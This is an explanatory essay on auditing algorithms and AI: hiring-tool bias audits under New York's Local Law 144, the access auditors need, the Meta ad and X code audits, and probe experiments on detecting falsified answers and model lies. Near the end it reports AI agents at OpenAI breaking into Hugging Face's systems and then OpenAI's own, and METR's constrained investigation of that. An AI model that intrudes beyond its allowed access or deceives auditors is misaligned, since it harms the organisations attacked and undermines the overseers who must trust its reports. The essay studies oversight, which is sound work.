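New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in 2023 and applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers may use such software only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, and they must publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

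The duty falls on employers, as Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) explain in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. The city's rules exclude auditors who helped develop or distribute the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but not auditors whom the employer selects and pays for the audit itself.

The auditor must calculate impact ratios by race and sex. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 applicants from one group and 30 of 150 from another. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.20, so the second group's impact ratio is 0.20 divided by 0.30, or about 0.67, which is below the customary threshold of 0.8. To reach 0.8, the tool would have needed to select six more people from the second group.

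Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish the figure of 0.67 and keep using the tool. A rejected applicant could still sue under ordinary discrimination law and might cite the published figure as evidence. This gives an employer with a bad result a reason not to publish it.

The law also leaves much of the audit method unspecified. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors must decide how to gain access to the algorithm and interpret the evidence. They may test the software alone or the entire hiring process around it. The two tests can give different results, since recruiters may choose unfairly from a list that the software compiled fairly.

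Groves and colleagues counted only 19 audits in the law's first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). For a paper at FAccT 2024, they interviewed 16 experts and practitioners about the law and found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a hiring tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. An employer could argue, for example, that its recruiters made the real decisions and the software only advised them. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

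*Null Compliance*, another paper at the same conference, approached the question from the applicant's side. Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so they could find an audit for fewer than one employer in twenty.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have decided that their software fell outside the definition. An outsider can't distinguish these employers from those that are hiding an audit or never commissioned one. Nearly all the published reports showed impact ratios above 0.8, but this is weak evidence about hiring software in general, because employers with worse results could have decided that the law did not apply to them.

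The city has struggled with the same problem. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law was "ineffective", and criticised how it handled complaints and how accurately it checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the city had particular trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

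### Would a profession help?

Accountants also take money from the companies they audit, but Brookings describes several pressures that discourage them from approving false accounts. They follow detailed auditing standards, can be sued if they negligently overlook fraud, and lose business if clients collapse soon after a clean report. Ernst & Young's reputation suffered after it missed an alleged $2 billion fraud at the German payments company Wirecard. Algorithmic auditors face much less pressure, because a biased hiring tool rarely bankrupts its owner and each rejected applicant sees only their own decision.

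Lam and colleagues want to bring algorithmic auditing closer to accounting. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), they propose assurance audits, in which an auditor judges a company against explicit criteria and issues a formal opinion on whether it meets them. Under their criteria for Local Law 144, the auditor would examine how the company controls the risk of discrimination and how it decides which harms to reduce first, as well as the impact ratio.

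An employer with a ratio of 0.67 would at least have to show the auditor how it makes such decisions. The criteria would also make it harder to present a superficial review like HireVue's as a full audit. Lam and colleagues have conducted audits under the New York law, which gives them practical experience but also a commercial interest in the profession they describe. Under their proposal, the employer would still pay the auditor.

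Terzis and colleagues are more pessimistic about who would run such a profession. Their 2024 FAccT paper is about the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes the largest online platforms pay for independent audits, and a similar British law. They expect large accounting firms and standards bodies to shape what auditing means, and warn that standard procedures, subcontracting and tight deadlines could crowd out the more ambitious methods researchers have developed.

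New York's experience partly supports both sides. The law left so much undefined that employers could exempt themselves, as advocates of firm standards would predict. But the one thing it defined precisely, the impact ratio, became the core of the audit, and a company can meet that requirement without checking whether its software identifies good employees. Among respondents to "Who Audits the Auditors?", 47 percent wanted the law to define audits explicitly, while 53 percent preferred standards and guidelines. O'Neil feared that a legal definition would be too narrow, while Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the auditing company Parity, feared that disingenuous firms would rush in to sell worthless audits if there were no definition.

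Proposals for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI models now address the financial relationship more directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties to the companies they examine. It also recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and limits on companies' ability to shop around for a lenient auditor.

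A cooling-off period would have filled a gap in the Pymetrics contract. Wilson had to promise not to work for the company's competitors, which protected its trade secrets, but the hope of a job at the audited company is more likely to impair an auditor's judgement. Limits on shopping for auditors would matter most where auditors have few potential clients. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an auditor who offends one could lose much of its income, and disclosure would reveal this dependence but not reduce it.

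## How much access does an auditor need?

An auditor who takes no money from a company may still depend on it for evidence. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out that the known outside audits of leading AI systems had relied almost entirely on submitting inputs and reading outputs. They argue that such audits can miss serious faults and give the public false confidence.

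### What each level of access allows

An auditor with black-box access can prove that a fault exists by finding an input that triggers it. Ruling out a fault is much harder, because a language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so the auditor has to guess which ones might reveal a fault. A developer who learns the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

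White-box access adds the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers it acquired in training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer). Auditors can use these to work out which inputs are likely to make the model fail, which is often faster than trial and error. They can also train the model a little further to see whether an ability the developer tried to remove comes back.

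Access to a model's internals can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tell conservative and liberal users what each wants to hear. An auditor who sees only outputs can compare many answers and report that they look alike. With access to the activations, the auditor can also check them for any trace of the user's politics. If the auditor finds none, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to the user's politics. However, the tools for reading activations are still imperfect, so the auditor might have missed a trace.

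Some companies offer grey-box access, which reveals a few internal values, such as the probability a model gives to each possible next word.

Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to information about how a company built and uses a system, including training data, source code, design documents and the results of the company's own tests. Internal auditors who follow SMACTR start with this kind of material. Having it helps an auditor trace a fault to its cause and decide what to test. If a company trained its model on ratings from an unrepresentative group of people, for example, the auditor knows to look for that group's biases. An auditor can also learn from internal test reports what the company knew and how it responded, which can't be learned from the model's weights.

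### The companies' objections

Developers worry that auditors could leak trade secrets or the model itself, which competitors could copy and criminals could misuse. Training data may also contain personal information that privacy law protects. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

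They reply that companies can give auditors deep access without handing over the model. Auditors could work remotely, through an interface that runs their analyses on the company's computers and prevents them from copying the weights. They could also work in a secure room at the company's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts could require confidentiality, as they do for financial auditors. A company's own staff may pose a greater risk of leaks, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors.

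This is a good but incomplete answer to the fear of leaks. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet worked out how to make a remote interface both flexible enough for a thorough audit and secure enough to stop someone reconstructing the model. Financial auditors also answer to regulators who can punish a breach of confidence. A thorough audit may also uncover faults that embarrass the company or expose it to lawsuits, and no safeguard removes that reason for refusing access.

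*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more cautious. It treats black-box access as the minimum every auditor should have and recommends more only when the question requires it. Black-box tests are easy to repeat, work on any type of model, and produce evidence that clearly concerns the system itself. But the paper concedes that they cannot show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. The two papers therefore disagree mainly about how much access auditors should have by default.

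### Testing Meta's advertising from outside

Outsiders can learn a good deal about a system without the company's cooperation if they can use it as customers. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested a change that Meta had made under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over alleged discrimination in housing adverts. Even when an advertiser wants to reach everyone, Meta's algorithms choose who sees the advert, and earlier audits had found that these choices were skewed by race and sex.

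Meta's remedy, the Variance Reduction System, calculates what share of an advert's views each group should receive, based on the group's share of all adverts recently shown to the people the advertiser is targeting. If men should receive 50 percent of the views but receive only 40 percent, the variance is 10 percent, because that fraction of views would have to move from women to men. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users to reduce the variance. The settlement requires Meta to keep variance by race within 10 percent for 81 percent of housing adverts with at least 1,000 views.

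A consultancy, Guidehouse, checks whether Meta complies. Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, though the Department of Justice had to consent. Every four months, Guidehouse receives figures from Meta, recalculates the variance and compares the results with the targets. It is mostly checking Meta's calculations, because it runs no test adverts, receives no cost information and cannot inspect Meta's internal data.

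Imana and colleagues bought adverts instead. They inferred from public statements that Meta applies the system to any advert that its buyer declares to be about housing, so they ran each advert twice, once with that declaration and once without. Meta may reject housing adverts that lack the declaration, so the researchers advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They built three audiences of 30,000 people from North Carolina's public voter records, each split equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each advert ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. They tested the six adverts on every audience, separately for race and sex, which made 36 comparisons.

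The system did what the settlement required, reducing variance by race from above 10 percent to below 10 percent in all 18 comparisons. But adverts under the system reached 9.82 percent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02 percent.

For the hair product, the researchers also looked at how many people in each group saw the advert. In four of six comparisons, the system reduced both numbers. Philosophers and computer scientists call this levelling down, where the gap narrows because the better-served group loses and the other gains nothing.

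The settlement counts views rather than the people reached, so an advert can meet a target of equal shares even if it reaches far fewer women than men. For example, an advert for a flat would meet the target if 100 men saw it once each and one woman saw it 100 times. The settlement also gives equal weight to every advert above a minimum size, so Meta could meet its targets without changing how it delivers the largest campaigns. In a sample of almost 33,000 political adverts, the largest 19 percent received 78.9 percent of the views. The researchers present this as a loophole and do not claim that Meta uses it.

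They also found that dividing the same $20 into four campaigns, one for each combination of race and sex, usually reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. Meta's design therefore caused the loss of reach, which fairness did not require.

Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, but the extension had little effect on the hair-product advert. Its audience was 55 to 60 percent Black when the researchers declared it a job or credit advert, compared with 60 to 65 percent without the system and about 43 percent when they declared it a housing advert.

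Working from outside Meta limited what the researchers could establish. Meta doesn't disclose the target shares, so they estimated them by averaging the results of adverts that had gone through the system. Those adverts were therefore bound to look fairly close to the target, which weakens the finding on variance but not those on reach and cost. The researchers also sent the two adverts in each pair to different audiences to stop them bidding against each other, and the two may have faced different competition from other advertisers. Results from $20 campaigns may not hold for large ones.

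### Reading part of X's code

Imana and colleagues could measure the effects of Meta's system but could not see how it set its bids. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) could read much of the code behind X's recommendations, because the company had voluntarily published about 615,000 lines of it, but they could not measure the system's effects. They had no access to X's engineers, its trained models or the settings it uses in practice. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back through the code until they reached something X had not released, which happened at 13 points.

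X's published code shows that a model predicts how likely a user is to like, reply to or repost each post, and that X combines such predictions using a set of weights. All 30 weights are zero in the published version because X sets the real values elsewhere. The auditors could therefore list the kinds of behaviour X can reward, but could not tell which ones it does.

Users on X can buy a blue checkmark. In 2023, X's ranking code multiplied the scores of checkmarked users' posts by four for viewers who followed the author and by two for everyone else. X no longer uses those multipliers, but its ranking model still receives the author's checkmark status, and an auditor can't tell from the code how much the checkmark raises a post's score, if at all. X could find out by scoring the same posts with the checkmark switched on and off.

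Partial code can also mislead auditors. Some of the published files belonged to an older version that the current timeline no longer uses, and they contained 36 references to missing settings. Bekavac and Mayer would have counted these as gaps in the live system if they had not checked which code still ran. Outsiders also cannot confirm that a company runs the code it publishes.

The auditors list what X would have to release to resolve each point where they got stuck. Researchers could use the list to request material under the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives vetted researchers access to some non-public data about large platforms. The act neither mentions source code nor excludes it.

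### What privacy protection can hide

Companies that share data often remove or alter parts of it to protect people's privacy. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated how this affects audits of two algorithms, one that predicted reoffending and one that predicted healthcare coverage. The simulated auditors had the simple task of measuring how differently an algorithm treated two groups. Some received aggregated statistics, and others received individual records, with or without the algorithm's outputs. Error rates could rise sharply when the researchers anonymised the individual records or removed information from them.

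In *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), a summary of the research, Zaccour and colleagues report that incomplete records raised the risk of underestimating disparities, and that synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones, tended to hide them. An audit that finds discrimination in such data therefore deserves more trust than one that finds none.

Aggregated statistics gave better measurements. The researchers protected them with differential privacy, which usually means adding a small amount of random noise to make it hard to learn anything about an individual. Auditors could still measure disparities accurately. But totals can't show why a disparity exists, and they hide any group the company chose not to count separately. For example, separate tables for race and sex would hide disparities between combinations of the two, which the Pymetrics audit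 also left out. Zaccour and colleagues recommend publishing aggregates as a minimum and letting auditors analyse complete records remotely in a secure environment.

### Which resources help most

Casper and colleagues based their argument on a review of existing techniques. In November 2026, Goyal, Cen and Ho ran experiments for *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varying the auditor's computing power, number of queries and access to the model's internals. For each combination, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job, then tested it on cases where they knew the right answer. A larger probe represented an auditor with more computing power. The lowest level of access covered only the model's answer, and higher levels added its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output.

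One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers used 1,650 small classifiers they had trained. Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. Access to the classifiers' internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising because a fairness gap is a property of the outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

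The arithmetic of sampling shows why. Suppose a hiring tool selects 30 percent of one group and 20 percent of another, so that the true gap is 0.10. An auditor submits *n* applications from each group. The standard error, roughly how far the measured gap will typically be from the true one, is

√[(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80) / *n*] = √(0.37 / *n*).

If the true gap between two groups is 0.10, an auditor with 100 applications per group would measure it with a standard error of about 0.06. The auditor could easily measure a gap of 0.04 or 0.16, and the range within two standard errors of 0.10 includes zero. With 1,000 applications per group, the standard error is about 0.02, small enough for the auditor to be confident that the gap is real.

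Queries are much less useful if the company falsifies its answers. To test this, Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 classifiers and gave the probe a mixture of honest responses and responses that the model had produced for a different input. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

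When the probe had only the model's yes-or-no answers, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe, because a false "yes" looks the same as an honest one. The numerical score behind the answer added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, and the one nearest the input 0.05. The average with all three was still only about 0.69, so even auditors with extensive access would make many mistakes. They may do better to hide that they are auditing. Imana and colleagues bought adverts as ordinary customers, which made it harder for Meta to treat them differently.

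The researchers also trained probes to detect lies by four publicly available language models. In the training examples, the models judged whether simple statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probes' AUROC by 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. With that layer and 100 examples, the probes scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no hidden layers. A company and an auditor might therefore be able to compromise on limited access.

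But the probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie, such as a model denying knowing something after a user stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the probes for two models did no better than chance. More training examples often made these results worse, perhaps because the probes learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie. An auditor won't know in advance how a model might lie, so 0.67 is the more realistic figure.

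The experiments on fairness gaps and false answers used small classifiers and synthetic data, so their exact figures may not apply to commercial systems. The lie-detection test used much larger models, but its examples came from a benchmark, not real use. The results support a narrower version of Casper and colleagues' argument: black-box access can be enough to measure unequal treatment, but it is a poor basis for an audit when the company might falsify the answers.

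### The terms at OpenAI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors of the leading AI companies be able to see model internals, training processes and governance records, and to interview staff. It notes that companies currently grant such access through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and can substantially influence what the auditors examine and publish.

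In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate the agents' behaviour. Goyal and colleagues describe this as the only external investigation, and its terms are public. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and addressed seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

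METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators' own report, confirms these terms and shows that OpenAI was more forthcoming than the summary suggests. METR, which evaluates AI models, supplied two of the investigators and contracted the third from Redwood Research. The three had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps in the evidence. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI said its own researchers could not query the main model either. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

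OpenAI nonetheless controlled much of the investigation. It set the range of dates and asked for one of the seven questions. The investigators could not examine the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards or its plans to prevent a recurrence. They had to request data because they could not search the company's systems. They also had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on an OpenAI model to analyse it. Copies of the same model had taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that its analysis was misleading.

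The redaction terms allowed METR to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without the report acknowledging it, and METR said OpenAI had not. METR also disclosed that, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future. METR stands by its conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of access would have had less reason to worry about this.
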